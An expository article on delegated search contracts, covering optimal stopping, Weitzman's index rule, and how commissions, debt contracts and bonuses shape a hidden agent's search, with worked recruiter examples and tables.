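# Contracts for delegated search when only the result can be seen

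## What the principal sees, and how search would go without an agent

In delegated search, a principal pays an agent to look through options and bring one back. Ulbricht (2016), in *Optimal delegated search with adverse selection and moral hazard*, counts recruiters, estate agents and insurance brokers among such agents, along with research centres looking for product ideas and lawyers looking for a line of defence. The agent bears the cost of searching and the principal gets most of the benefit, so they disagree about how long the search should go on. The theory of delegated search studies which payment rules bring them into agreement, and how much those rules cost.

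Suppose a firm pays a recruiter to fill a post, and after a few weeks the recruiter sends one candidate. The firm can interview her and judge fairly well what she is worth. It cannot tell how many people the recruiter considered, who they were, in what order they were considered, or whether someone better dropped out. The candidate may be the best of twenty or just the first person the recruiter reached. Asking for a record of the search would not help much. As Ulbricht points out, some searching, such as thinking, leaves nothing to observe, and other searching leaves only soft evidence that the agent can easily manipulate.

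The firm does see the value of the candidate it receives. Most of the theory takes this value to be verifiable, meaning that both sides observe it and a court can enforce a contract based on it. The principal's only tool is then a schedule that fixes the agent's pay for each value the agent might present (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025, *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*). The assumption is nearly true for a house sale, since the price is on the contract. It is much less realistic for recruiting, because a new employee's worth may take years to emerge and a firm whose payment depends on that worth has a reason to understate it.

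The firm faces what economists call moral hazard. It cannot see the agent's actions, so pay can depend only on their results. Private information is a separate problem, in which the agent knows something before signing that the principal does not, such as how good the available candidates tend to be. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, separates the two by timing. Under moral hazard, the parties know the same things when they sign, and the agent then acts unobserved.

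Limited liability means that the agent never has to pay the principal, whatever the search turns up. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, note that it also rules out trivial but unrealistic solutions, such as a recruiter buying the vacancy from the firm outright. Rent is the agent's expected earnings beyond the cost of searching and the value of refusing the job.

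The first best is the best outcome the two parties could reach if the principal could observe and direct the search, and the second best is the best they can reach when the principal cannot. Measuring how much a contract loses requires knowing the first best, so we begin with a firm that does its own searching.

### Searching on one's own account

Suppose each examination of a candidate, or draw, costs c and reveals that candidate's value x. The candidates look alike beforehand, and their values come independently from a distribution the firm knows. The firm can also go back to any candidate it has already seen, which search theorists call recall.

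Let y be the best value so far. One more draw helps only if x turns out larger than y, and then it helps by x − y. The expected gain from drawing once more is therefore E[max(x − y, 0)], where E stands for the average over all the values x might take. This gain shrinks as y rises, because there is less room for improvement. At some value r it exactly equals the cost of the draw:

c = E[max(x − r, 0)]

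This r is the reservation value. Another draw is worth its cost only if the result in hand is below r, so the searcher stops at the first result of r or higher.

Comparing stopping with one further draw is enough to decide when to stop. With recall, y can never fall, so once y has reached r, every later draw has an expected gain of at most c. The expected gain from any run of further draws therefore cannot exceed its total cost.

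For the same reason, the history of the search doesn't affect the threshold. The firm can't recover money already spent, whether it stops or continues. The rejected values don't help it predict the next candidate, since the draws are independent and the firm knew the distribution at the outset. A firm that has seen thirty poor candidates should therefore hold out for the same r as a firm that has seen none. If the firm didn't know the distribution, thirty poor candidates could be evidence that the whole field is poor, and the threshold should then change.

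McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, derived the equation differently, for an unemployed worker considering job offers. Let V be the value of searching optimally. The worker should accept an offer if it is worth at least V, since rejecting it means starting again with a prospect worth V. If each offer is acceptable with probability P, the worker needs 1/P offers on average. So V equals the average value of an acceptable offer minus c/P, and rearranging gives the equation above with V in place of r. The threshold r is therefore also the value of the whole search, net of its costs, when the supply of options is unlimited.

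A numerical case makes this concrete. Let values be uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value in that range is equally likely, and let c = 0.02. The expected gain above r is then (1 − r)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives (1 − r)² = 0.04, and r = 0.8. One draw in five reaches 0.8, so the search takes five draws on average and costs 0.10. The accepted value lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1, averaging 0.90. That leaves a surplus of 0.80, equal to r as it should be. Other thresholds do worse:

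| Stopping threshold | Average draws | Average search cost | Average accepted value | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Searching too long can reduce the surplus, just as stopping too soon can. Holding out for 0.9 produces the best candidates in the table, but the surplus is no higher than when settling for 0.6. A principal who considered only the value delivered and ignored the cost of the search would search too long.

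The threshold falls as the cost of a draw rises. Here r = 1 − √(2c), so quadrupling the cost from 0.02 to 0.08 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. McCall shows that a worker who overestimates the available wages searches longer than planned, and longer than a well-informed worker would. In the running example, a searcher who wrongly thinks values run up to 1.1 sets the threshold at about 0.89, expects to need about five draws, makes about nine, and ends with a surplus of 0.76.

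If the firm delegates to a recruiter who quietly stops at 0.6, half of the candidates delivered will still be worth 0.8 or more, and the firm will have no grounds for complaint. The other half will be worth between 0.6 and 0.8, which reveals the early stop only to a firm that knows the distribution and the search cost as well as the recruiter does. A firm that is unsure of the field cannot distinguish a short search from a poor supply of candidates, which Ulbricht identifies as the principal's main difficulty. Even a reliable count of draws would tell the firm little in a single case, because a recruiter who searches correctly stops after one draw a fifth of the time and needs more than ten draws about one time in nine.

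### When the options differ

Job candidates usually differ in how risky they are and how much they cost to assess. With such differences, the searcher has to choose what to examine next as well as when to stop. The number of possible plans becomes very large because each choice could depend on everything found so far.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, showed that the best plan is nevertheless simple. The paper's image is a set of closed boxes, each with its own cost of opening and its own distribution of prizes, and the problem has gone by the name of Pandora's box ever since. For each box i, the searcher computes a reservation value, or index, from the equation already derived, using that box's own cost and distribution:

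cᵢ = E[max(xᵢ − rᵢ, 0)]

The searcher then opens boxes in descending order of index and stops when the best value found so far exceeds the index of every unopened box. Each box's index depends only on that box. If the boxes are identical, the rule reduces to the single threshold r.

Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, gives an example with three schools that a student can visit at a cost of 0.25 each before choosing one:

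| School | Possible values (with probabilities) | Average value | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (1/4), 2 (1/2), 5 (1/4) | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | 0 (1/2), 3 (1/2) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 (2/3), 1.5 (17/60), 10 (1/20) | 0.925 | 5 |

For school C, only the value of 10 can exceed the index, so the equation is 0.25 = 0.05 × (10 − r), and r = 5. Although C has by far the worst average, the student should visit it first. If C is worth 10, the search ends. Otherwise the student visits A, stops if it is worth 5, and goes on to B if it is not, because the best value found so far is then at most 2, which is below B's index of 2.5.

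Weitzman explains why the student should start with the long shot. The student could visit any of these schools later, so the only reason to visit one now is the chance that it ends the search, and a bad outcome can't end it. Moving probability among values below the index therefore leaves the index unchanged, while spreading out the values at the top raises it. If a box holds a prize R with probability p and nothing otherwise, its index is R − c/p. The order may make little difference to the payoff. In Doval's example, the full rule is worth about 2.70, and starting with A and searching optimally from there is worth about 2.69.

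*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) explains why the rule works, using an argument that Kleinberg and coauthors found in 2016. A box's capped value is the smaller of its value and its index. By the definition of the index, the cost of opening a box equals, on average, the part of its value above the index. A searcher who pays the cost therefore does no better on average than one who opens boxes for free but receives only capped values. The searcher does strictly worse if they sometimes find a value above a box's index and then take another box, because they have paid for an excess they don't collect. This never happens under Weitzman's rule, because a value above its own index also exceeds every remaining index and so ends the search. The expected surplus under the rule therefore equals the expected maximum of the capped values, and no other plan can exceed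 it.

The same method works when the supply of candidates is limited. If the firm in the running example has only five candidates, it caps each value at 0.8, and the expected maximum of the five capped values is about 0.76, compared with 0.80 when the supply is endless. In about a third of such searches no candidate reaches 0.8, and the firm takes the best of the five, which may mean recalling an earlier one. With an endless supply, the searcher always takes the last candidate examined, so it never needs recall.

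Weitzman acknowledged that the rule "does not readily generalize." It can fail if the searcher may open only some of the boxes, or if one box's contents are informative about another's. It also assumes that the searcher must examine an option before taking it. Doval drops that assumption and finds that the order can reverse. With only A and B on offer, the student should visit B first despite its lower index, because if B is worthless, the student can take A without visiting it. That plan is worth about 2.63, compared with 2.56 for Weitzman's. The exception matters for delegation because a recruiter who can forward a CV without an interview faces Doval's problem rather than Weitzman's.

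### From search theory to contracts

Neither McCall nor Weitzman needed a contract, because in their main models the person who pays for the search also keeps what is found. The theory of contracts under moral hazard developed separately. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) asked how a principal and an agent should divide a payoff when the agent's effort changes the odds and the principal sees the payoff but not the effort. Holmstrom considered only risk-averse agents, since the problem can be avoided when the agent is risk-neutral. Harris and Raviv (1979) likewise found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent. Models of delegated search often assume the agent is risk-neutral, so when they fall short of the first best, the cause is usually limited liability or private information.

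Ulbricht joins the two lines of work by delegating McCall's stopping problem to an agent. Durandard and colleagues do the same with Weitzman's boxes. They observe that in most earlier work on delegated search, the agent draws repeatedly from the same distribution, so it chooses how long to search but not what to search for. Computer scientists have since studied the problem with differing options as well. In *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids* (2026), for instance, an agent privately surveys investments in any order and hands over the best set found.

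*Contract Design for Sequential Actions* (2024) states the link between the two theories. If the contract pays t(x) for a delivered value x, the agent faces their own Pandora's box problem, with the same costs but with t(x) replacing x in each box. The agent still searches by threshold or by index, but computes both from the pay t(x) instead of the value x.

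## How flat fees, commissions, bonuses and debt contracts change the search

A recruiter who earns t(x) for a candidate worth x follows the usual stopping equation, with the pay in place of the value:

c = E[max(t(x) − v, 0)]

The agent keeps searching until a candidate would earn it more than v, so the contract sets a threshold, the candidate value above which the pay exceeds v. With an endless supply of candidates, v is also what the agent expects to earn after search costs. If refusing the job is worth nothing, v is the agent's rent, and the agent turns the job down if v is negative. The principal can therefore work out both the length of the search and the agent's profit from one equation.

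Ulbricht derives the agent's search in this way and adds the condition that pay never falls as the value rises. An agent who would earn less for a better candidate could hide some of the candidate's merits, so a schedule with falling pay would not work as written. The condition matters because the best contract in a general moral hazard problem sometimes pays less for a better result, as Dütting and colleagues point out.

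Suppose again that candidates' values are uniform between 0 and 1, that each draw costs 0.02, and that both sides know this. A principal who could direct the search would set the threshold at 0.8 and earn 0.80 on average after search costs.

### Flat fees and commissions

With a flat fee f for any candidate, the equation gives v = f − 0.02. Delivering any candidate earns the recruiter f, which is more than v, so they deliver the first one they examine, who is worth 0.5 on average. The lowest fee a recruiter would accept is 0.02, which leaves the principal 0.48. Raising the fee does not lead to more search. If the fee is carelessly worded to cover any delivery at all, the recruiter may not examine even one candidate. In the model of Durandard and colleagues, the agent can always hand over something worthless without examining anything, and such a fee would reward that too.

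Under a commission, the agent receives a share α of the value, so t(x) = αx. Dividing the equation by α gives

c/α = E[max(x − v/α, 0)]

This is the stopping equation of an owner whose draws cost c/α. At a commission of 15%, the recruiter searches as if each draw cost 0.133, almost seven times the true figure, because the recruiter pays for the whole draw but collects only 15% of any improvement. The threshold is 1 − √(2c/α), or 0.48. A recruiter holding a candidate worth 0.48 stops, even though another draw would cost only 0.02 and raise the value by 0.13 on average.

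The table shows the effect of different commissions, with rounded figures:

| Commission | Threshold | Average draws | Average value delivered | Principal keeps | Agent's rent | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.6 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 0.48 | 1.9 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
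| 50% | 0.72 | 3.5 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The principal does best with a commission of about 15%. Raising it to 25% would increase the average value delivered by 0.06 but the recruiter's pay by 0.09, because the higher rate also applies to value the recruiter would have delivered anyway. The principal therefore chooses a commission that leaves the search much too short. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) finds the same conflict when an agent looks for a breakthrough in return for a fixed share of its value. A larger share makes the agent search more broadly and succeed sooner, but it leaves the principal a smaller share, so the principal prefers a contract under which the search is narrower than the first best.

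The size of the loss depends on the distribution. Suppose half the candidates are worth 0.5 and half are worth 1, and each draw still costs 0.02. A recruiter holding a 0.5 gains 0.25α on average from another draw, so a commission of 8% is just enough to make them hold out for a 1. The principal keeps 0.92, out of a possible 0.96. Any rate above 8% pays the recruiter more without changing the search. When values come in a finite number of levels, Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior (2024), in *Designing Exploration Contracts*, find the best commission by listing the rates at which the agent's behaviour changes and trying each one. However, Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2024), in *Sequential Contracts*, construct cases with many unlike options in which the best commission earns the principal only a small fraction of what a more flexible contract would.

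### From a commission to a debt contract

A commission uses one number for two purposes. The share α decides how long the agent searches, and it also decides how the two sides divide the money. The principal can separate these by paying the share only on value above some hurdle h:

t(x) = α · max(x − h, 0)

A hurdle no higher than the agent's threshold doesn't change that threshold. It reduces the pay for every candidate the agent would accept, now or later, by αh, so stopping and continuing become less attractive by the same amount. Its only effect is to reduce the agent's rent by αh.

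If the principal pays the 15% commission only on value above 0.48, the recruiter searches exactly as before, but their rent falls from 0.07 to zero and the principal now keeps 0.70. The principal then collects the whole surplus, shown in the last column of the table, and so has no reason to keep the share low. A 50% share above a hurdle of 0.72 gives the principal 0.79, and a 100% share above a hurdle of 0.8 gives the principal 0.80, the first best.

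A contract that pays the agent everything above 0.8 is called a debt contract because the principal, like a lender, takes everything up to a fixed level and the agent keeps the excess. One draw in five exceeds 0.8, by an average of 0.10, so each draw earns the agent 0.02 on average, which equals its cost. The principal receives exactly 0.80 every time.

Hoefer and colleagues prove a more general version. If the agent gets nothing from the search except the principal's payment, paying the agent the amount by which the value exceeds the reservation value gives the principal as much as searching in person. No contract could do better, because the agent's expected pay has to cover their costs, and the principal could run the same search and pay those costs directly.

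As long as the agent takes the job, the debt level determines only the split. At a level of 0.7, the agent still holds out for 0.8, and the principal gets 0.70 while the agent earns a rent of 0.10. Durandard and colleagues show that debt lowers the index of every option by the same amount, so it doesn't distort the decision to stop. They recommend debt to a principal who does not know all of the agent's options. Setting the level too high is a more serious mistake than setting it too low. At 0.85, a draw earns the agent about 0.011 on average but costs 0.02, so nobody takes the job.

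The principal could also sell the project. The recruiter pays the firm 0.8, the net value of the search, for the right to fill the post and then keeps the candidate's full value. The recruiter then bears all the costs and gets all the benefits, so they search as the firm would. The 2014 working-paper version of Ulbricht uses this sale as its efficient contract. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* notes that an agent who could make payments to the principal would buy the problem, which would remove the inefficiency.

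Unlike a debt contract, a sale makes the agent owe the price whatever happens, which limited liability forbids. With only five candidates to look through, the project would be worth about 0.76. If the recruiter bought it at that price, the best candidate would be worth less than the price in about a quarter of searches, and the recruiter would lose money even before counting the cost of the draws. Under a debt contract, the recruiter can lose at most the cost of the draws.

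### Paying a bonus for reaching a target

A bonus contract pays a fixed sum if the candidate's value exceeds a target and nothing otherwise. Write F(T) for the share of candidates worth T or less. A draw then earns the bonus with probability 1 − F(T), so the smallest bonus that covers the cost of drawing is

bonus = c / (1 − F(T))

Suppose the target is 0.8, each draw costs the recruiter 0.02, and a candidate has a 0.2 chance of passing. The recruiter keeps drawing until a candidate passes, which takes five draws and costs 0.10 on average. A bonus of 0.02/0.2 = 0.10 just covers that cost. The candidate who passes is worth 0.90 on average, so the principal keeps 0.80 after paying the bonus.

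The same formula works for any target. For example, a target of 0.9 requires a bonus of 0.20 and leaves the principal 0.75. The agent earns no rent at any target, so the principal again receives the whole surplus and does best by choosing the efficient target.

The bonus and the debt contract give both sides the same amounts on average, but they spread the risk differently. Under the debt contract the principal always gets 0.80, and the agent's pay varies between 0 and 0.20. Under the bonus the agent always gets 0.10 in the end, and the principal's return varies between 0.70 and 0.90. Ulbricht favours the bonus partly because the agent never has to pay anything and the agent's pay doesn't depend on chance. The amount of searching still varies, however. In Ulbricht's model searching takes effort rather than money, so a dislike of financial risk doesn't matter. A recruiter who pays for each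 draw in cash has about one chance in nine of needing more than ten draws, and then spends over 0.20 to earn 0.10.

### Why the agent earns no rent

Limited liability normally costs the principal something. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which an agent can do nothing and produce nothing, do a moderate job at a cost of 1, or do a thorough job at a cost of 2. The moderate job produces a result worth 7 half the time, and the thorough job does so five times in six. The rest of the time, either job produces a result worth 1.

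The thorough job creates a surplus of 4. The best contract pays the agent 3 for the result worth 7, so the agent receives 2.5 on average, 0.5 more than the work costs. The principal gets 3.5, compared with 3 from the best commission.

The principal can't lower the bonus below 3, because the agent would then choose moderate work over thorough work. Thorough work costs the agent 1 more and raises the chance of success by a third, so the agent needs a bonus of at least 3 to justify the extra effort. But the total cost of thorough work averages only 2.4 per success, which leaves the agent a rent of 0.6 per success on average. The rent arises here because effort has diminishing returns, so a bonus large enough to justify the last bit of effort overpays for the rest.

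Sequential search has no diminishing returns of this kind. Suppose the recruiter plans to give up after n failed draws. The chance of earning the bonus is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the expected cost is 0.10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), because the recruiter pays for a later draw only if the earlier ones have failed. The expected cost is thus 0.10 per unit of success probability, whether the recruiter plans one draw or fifty. The bonus of 0.10 that makes the next draw worthwhile therefore also exactly covers the expected cost of all the draws before it.

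This depends on the recruiter seeing each result before paying for the next draw. If the recruiter instead had to book and pay for all the interviews in advance, a fifth interview would help only if the first four failed and the fifth succeeded, which happens about 8% of the time. The bonus would have to rise to 0.24 to make the recruiter book five. Their expected pay would be 0.16 and the interviews would cost 0.10, leaving a rent of 0.06. Limited liability would then cost the principal money, as it does in the textbook case.

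### When the agent is indifferent

At a bonus of exactly 0.10, each draw costs the recruiter as much as it earns on average, so the recruiter is indifferent between searching and giving up. The principal gets the full 0.80 only if the recruiter searches anyway. Ulbricht assumes that an indifferent agent continues searching, and notes that otherwise the principal would have to leave the agent a marginal rent.

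For the decision to search, it matters little whether we assume that an indifferent recruiter does what the principal wants. A bonus of 0.101 gives the recruiter a positive expected gain from every draw and costs the principal an extra 0.001. Contract theorists usually defend the assumption this way. Dütting and colleagues, for example, argue that a small change in the payments would make the agent strictly prefer the right action.

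The bonus and the debt contract pay nothing for a candidate below the target, so after a failed search the recruiter has no financial reason to deliver the best one found. Suppose again that there are only five candidates. In about a third of searches nobody passes 0.8, and the best of the five is then worth 0.67 on average. The recruiter may send the worst of the five instead, or send nobody. The principal expects about 0.76 if the recruiter always delivers the best candidate, but 0.54 if the recruiter delivers nobody after a failed search. A bonus of 0.101 does not solve this problem, because it still pays nothing below the target.

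Durandard and colleagues suggest paying the larger of a very small share of the value and the excess of the value over the debt level. In the example, the principal could offer the larger of 1% of the value and the excess over 0.79. The recruiter then always earns a little more from a better candidate, so he hands over the best one. The threshold stays at 0.8, because a candidate below it earns him less than 0.01, while searching on earns him an expected 0.01 as long as good draws remain attractive at that level. The principal gives up about 0.01 in all. In their proofs, Ezra and colleagues similarly add a tiny share of the principal's own profit to the agent's pay, which settles every tie in the principal's favour.

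### Paying for the draws instead

Ulbricht shows that a principal who wants more searching can pay for it directly if the principal can verify the draws and their results. The contract pays Nc for N draws, so the agent breaks even on a search of any length and is willing to follow the efficient rule. This works even if only the agent knows how good the field is, because the agent breaks even whether the field is rich or poor and so has no reason to misdescribe it.

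The bonus is the efficient contract in the opposite case, where the draws are hidden but both sides know the distribution they come from. So in Ulbricht's model, neither hidden draws nor the searcher's private knowledge of the distribution causes inefficiency on its own.

Reimbursement fails when the principal has to take the agent's word for N. The recruiter can examine one candidate, bill for five, and keep 0.08. Counting interviews isn't enough, because a recruiter can pad the count with hopeless candidates who take little time to see. Hoefer and colleagues rule out reimbursement in their model because the principal cannot see which inspections took place. Other models allow it. *Delegated Pandora's box* (2022), for example, considers arrangements in which the principal covers all or a fixed percentage of the search costs and the recruitment agency supplies only its time and expertise.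 Those arrangements suit costs with a reliable invoice, such as an advertisement or a laboratory test.

The principal knows that an efficient search takes five draws on average, which cost 0.10. If the principal paid this up front as a flat fee, the recruiter would make one draw and keep the remaining 0.08, leaving the principal with 0.40. Paying the same 0.10 only for a candidate above 0.8 doubles the principal's return.

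### Misjudging the cost of a draw

The formula for the bonus includes c, which the principal may have to guess. Suppose the principal believes that a draw costs 0.02 and writes the contract accordingly. The table gives the principal's return followed by the agent's rent for three true costs:

| True cost of a draw | Best possible surplus | Bonus of 0.10 above 0.8 | Debt at 0.8 | 15% commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
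| 0.010 | 0.86 | 0.80 and 0.05 | 0.80 and 0.06 | 0.69 and 0.10 |
| 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.80 and 0 | 0.80 and 0 | 0.63 and 0.07 |
| 0.025 | 0.78 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.60 and 0.06 |

If a draw actually costs 0.025, the recruiter refuses the bonus contract because a draw earns them only 0.02 on average. No search takes place, and a surplus of 0.78 is lost. The debt contract fails in the same way. The recruiter still accepts the commission because it leaves them a rent, and a rise in the cost of searching reduces that rent before it makes them refuse.

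If a draw costs only 0.01, the mistake is much less harmful. The efficient threshold is 0.86, but the recruiter still stops at 0.8 because they would be paid no more for a better candidate. They spend 0.05 on average to earn 0.10 and keep the other 0.05. The total surplus is 0.85, only slightly below the best possible. The debt contract produces a higher total surplus because the agent keeps every gain above 0.8 and so raises the threshold to 0.86, although the principal gets none of the benefit.

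Since guessing too low hurts the principal much more than guessing too high, an unsure principal should design the contract for a cost near the top of the plausible range. For a cost of 0.025, the right contract is a bonus of about 0.112 for a candidate above 0.776. It gives the principal 0.776 whether the true cost is 0.025 or 0.02, while the bonus of 0.10 gives 0.80 if the cost is 0.02 and nothing if it is 0.025. The larger bonus is better if the principal thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that the cost is 0.025. A principal who isn't certain of the cost should therefore aim to overpay a little rather than copy the efficient zero-rent contract exactly.

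### When hidden search becomes costly

In the running example, the principal loses nothing by being unable to see the search. That depends on several assumptions, the first being that a court can verify the candidate's value. Under the bonus contract, the court's task is fairly simple because it only has to decide whether the candidate passed the target. But the entire 0.10 depends on that decision, so both sides have good reason to dispute the value of a candidate worth about 0.8. Under the debt contract, a disagreement of 0.01 about the value changes the pay by only 0.01, but the parties need an exact figure for every candidate above the debt level.

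The example also assumes that the principal loses nothing from delay. Delay often hurts home sellers, and this can change which contract is best. *The Principal‐Agent Relationship in Real Estate Brokerage Services* (Arnold, 1992) compares a flat fee, a percentage commission and consignment, in which the owner typically receives an agreed sum and the broker keeps the excess. In Arnold's model, both sides discount the future and the owner pays to hold the house until it sells, and only the commission can produce the first-best search.

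The running example shows why a cost of delay favours the commission. Suppose each draw costs the broker 0.02, as before, and the owner 0.01 in upkeep. The efficient threshold falls to about 0.76, because a draw now costs the two of them 0.03. A broker with a debt contract ignores the owner's cost and still holds out for 0.8, whatever the debt level. A commission makes the broker less patient, and a commission of two-thirds produces the efficient threshold, since 0.02 divided by two-thirds is 0.03. It would also give the broker most of the surplus unless the broker paid something for the listing. A bonus with its target lowered to 0.76 would produce the same search more cheaply, but Arnold's comparison doesn't include one. *The Incentive Effects of Flat-Fee and Percentage Commissions for Real Estate Brokers* is less favourable to the commission, and concludes that in general neither it nor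 a flat fee perfectly aligns the broker's interests with the owner's.

The assumption that both sides know the odds is the hardest to defend, because principals often hire agents for their knowledge of the field. Suppose the recruiter knows that values run up to 1.1, while the firm believes they stop at 1. The bonus of 0.10 now takes fewer than four draws to earn, and the recruiter makes a profit of about 0.03. If the firm asks how good the field is, the recruiter has a reason to call it poor, to get an easier target or a larger bonus. The firm doesn't see how long the search takes, so it can't use that to check the answer. Ulbricht finds that the search then almost always stops too early, even when the firm offers the best possible menu of bonuses.

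## When the agent knows more about what can be found

An experienced recruiter usually knows how good the pool of candidates is before taking the job, and the firm often doesn't. Ulbricht models the quality of the pool as a state, θ, that determines the distribution of candidates' values. The recruiter learns the state before signing the contract. The firm knows only which states are possible and how likely each one is, and it still can't observe the search.

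Unverifiable draws and an unknown state are each harmless on their own. A firm that doesn't know the state can reimburse the agent's draws if it can verify them, and a firm that can't verify draws can still set the right target and bonus if it knows the state. When the firm has neither piece of information, it can't use either remedy.

A candidate worth 0.65 could come from a proper search of a poor field or from a search of a rich field that stopped early. A recruiter who stopped early has an incentive to say the field was poor.

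### A field that may be good or bad

Ulbricht allows a continuous range of states, but two are enough to show the logic. Suppose the field is equally likely to be good or bad. Candidates' values are uniform between 0 and 1 in a good field and between 0 and 0.8 in a bad one, and each draw costs 0.02. The efficient threshold r is 0.80 in the good field, as before. In the bad field it solves (0.8 − r)²/1.6 = 0.02, which gives 0.62.

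If the firm knew whether the field was good or bad, it would offer a bonus of 0.10 for a candidate above 0.80 in the good field. In the bad field, it would offer 0.089 for a candidate above 0.62, because a draw there exceeds 0.62 about 22% of the time. The recruiter would earn no rent, and the firm would keep 0.80 or 0.62, for an average of 0.711.

Suppose the firm doesn't know the state, so it offers both contracts and lets the recruiter choose. In a good field, earning the 0.10 bonus costs the recruiter 0.10 on average, which leaves no profit. But passing the lower target in a good field takes only 2.6 draws on average. Those draws cost 0.053 and the bonus is 0.089, for a profit of 0.037. So the recruiter claims the field is bad and stops at the first candidate worth at least 0.62. A recruiter in a bad field gains nothing by claiming it is good, because nobody there is worth more than 0.80.

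The firm can make honesty worthwhile for the recruiter by raising the good-field bonus by 0.037, to 0.137. The search is then efficient in both states, but the recruiter earns a rent of 0.037 whenever the field is good. The firm keeps 0.692 on average.

It can do slightly better by making the lie less profitable. The rent is the difference between what the bad-field target costs to reach in a bad field and what it costs in a good one. For a target T, this is

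rent = 0.016/(0.8 − T) − 0.02/(1 − T)

Lowering T reduces the rent. The first small cut barely reduces the surplus from a bad field, which peaks at T = 0.62 and is nearly flat there. The firm should keep cutting until the next cut would lose as much surplus as it saves in rent, at about T = 0.57. The best menu offers a bonus of 0.123 for a candidate above 0.80 and 0.070 for a candidate above 0.57. The rent falls to 0.023, and the firm keeps 0.696 on average.

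The table compares the menu with simpler offers:

| What the firm offers | Threshold in a good field | Threshold in a bad field | Rent in a good field | Firm keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right bonus, if it knew the state | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.711 |
| The best menu of bonuses | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.023 | 0.696 |
| A menu with efficient thresholds | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.037 | 0.692 |
| A bonus of 0.089 above 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.037 | 0.671 |
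| Debt at 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.179 | 0.621 |
| A 15% commission | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.073 | 0.557 |
| A bonus of 0.10 above 0.80 | 0.80 | No search | 0 | 0.400 |

The recruiter's private information costs the firm 0.014, or about 2% of what it could otherwise earn. Most of this is rent, and only about 0.003 is surplus lost through stopping early. The choice of contract matters much more. A firm that offers debt at 0.62 gets efficient search in both states but gives the recruiter all the benefit of a good field. Selling the project has the same weakness. The recruiter always buys at a price of 0.62, but at 0.80 buys only when the field is good.

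### The constraints on the menu

In the general problem, the firm offers a separate payment schedule t_θ for each state θ and lets the recruiter choose among them. Write F̄(T|θ) for the chance that one draw exceeds T in state θ, so that a search with threshold T takes 1/F̄(T|θ) draws on average. A recruiter in state θ who picks the schedule meant for state θ′, and then searches with threshold T, expects to earn

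u(θ′, θ) = E[t_θ′(x) | x > T, θ] − c/F̄(T|θ)

The participation constraint requires the honest choice to be worth at least as much as refusing the job:

u(θ, θ) ≥ 0

The truth-telling constraint requires it to be worth at least as much as any lie:

u(θ, θ) ≥ u(θ′, θ) for every θ′

The search constraint recognises that the recruiter chooses the threshold T after choosing a schedule. As in the last section, T satisfies

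c = E[max(t_θ′(x) − t_θ′(T), 0) | θ]

Under a bonus contract, pay jumps at the target, so this equation becomes two inequalities. One more draw must be worth at least c to a recruiter whose best candidate is at or below T, and less than c to one whose best candidate is above T.

The problem is complicated because a recruiter who misreports the state can also search for longer or shorter than an honest recruiter would with the same contract. Ulbricht first considers only liars who copy the honest threshold, which gives a minimum rent that any menu must pay. Ulbricht then shows that a menu of bonuses pays exactly that minimum and still satisfies all the constraints.

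### Why fixed bonuses keep the rent down

Consider two neighbouring states, one slightly better than the other. In the better state, the recruiter can take the contract meant for the worse one, aim for the same target and reach it with fewer draws. The honest contract must be worth at least this saving on top of what the recruiter earns in the worse state. Adding up the savings from the worst state to the actual one gives the lower bound on the rent U(θ):

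U(θ) ≥ ∫ −∂/∂s [c/F̄(T(s)|s)] ds, from the worst state to θ

Here T(s) is the threshold the firm wants in state s, and the derivative holds that threshold fixed while the field improves. With two states, the sum has one step, which is the 0.023 in the example.

A contract that pays more for better candidates gives a liar a second gain. In a better field, the candidates who pass the target tend to be further above it, so the contract pays the liar more than it pays an honest recruiter. A fixed bonus removes this gain because it pays the same for every candidate above the target. The firm can't remove the first gain as long as it wants a selective search in the worse state.

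The debt contract in the table shows how large the second gain can be. Debt at 0.62 leaves the recruiter a rent of 0.179 in a good field. Of this, 0.037 comes from needing fewer draws to pass 0.62, which the recruiter would also gain under a bonus. Another 0.10 comes from finding better candidates above 0.62, and the last 0.042 comes from holding out for 0.80 instead of stopping at 0.62. A bonus and a debt contract are equally good for the firm when both sides know the field, but the bonus is much cheaper when only the recruiter knows it.

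The bonus for each state therefore covers the expected cost of the search plus the minimum rent:

bonus(θ) = c/F̄(T(θ)|θ) + U(θ)

### How far the thresholds fall

Raising the target in one state increases the rent in every better state, so the firm should count that rent as part of the cost of searching. Ulbricht's equation for the second-best threshold adds it to the cost of a draw:

c + D(T, θ) = E[max(x − T, 0) | θ]

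Write H(T|θ) for the number of extra draws the recruiter needs, on average, per unit increase in the target. It is the slope of 1/F̄ as T rises. Write P(θ) for the probability that the state is no better than θ, and p(θ) for the corresponding density. The agency cost D is then

D(T, θ) = c × (1 − P(θ))/p(θ) × (−∂H/∂θ)/H

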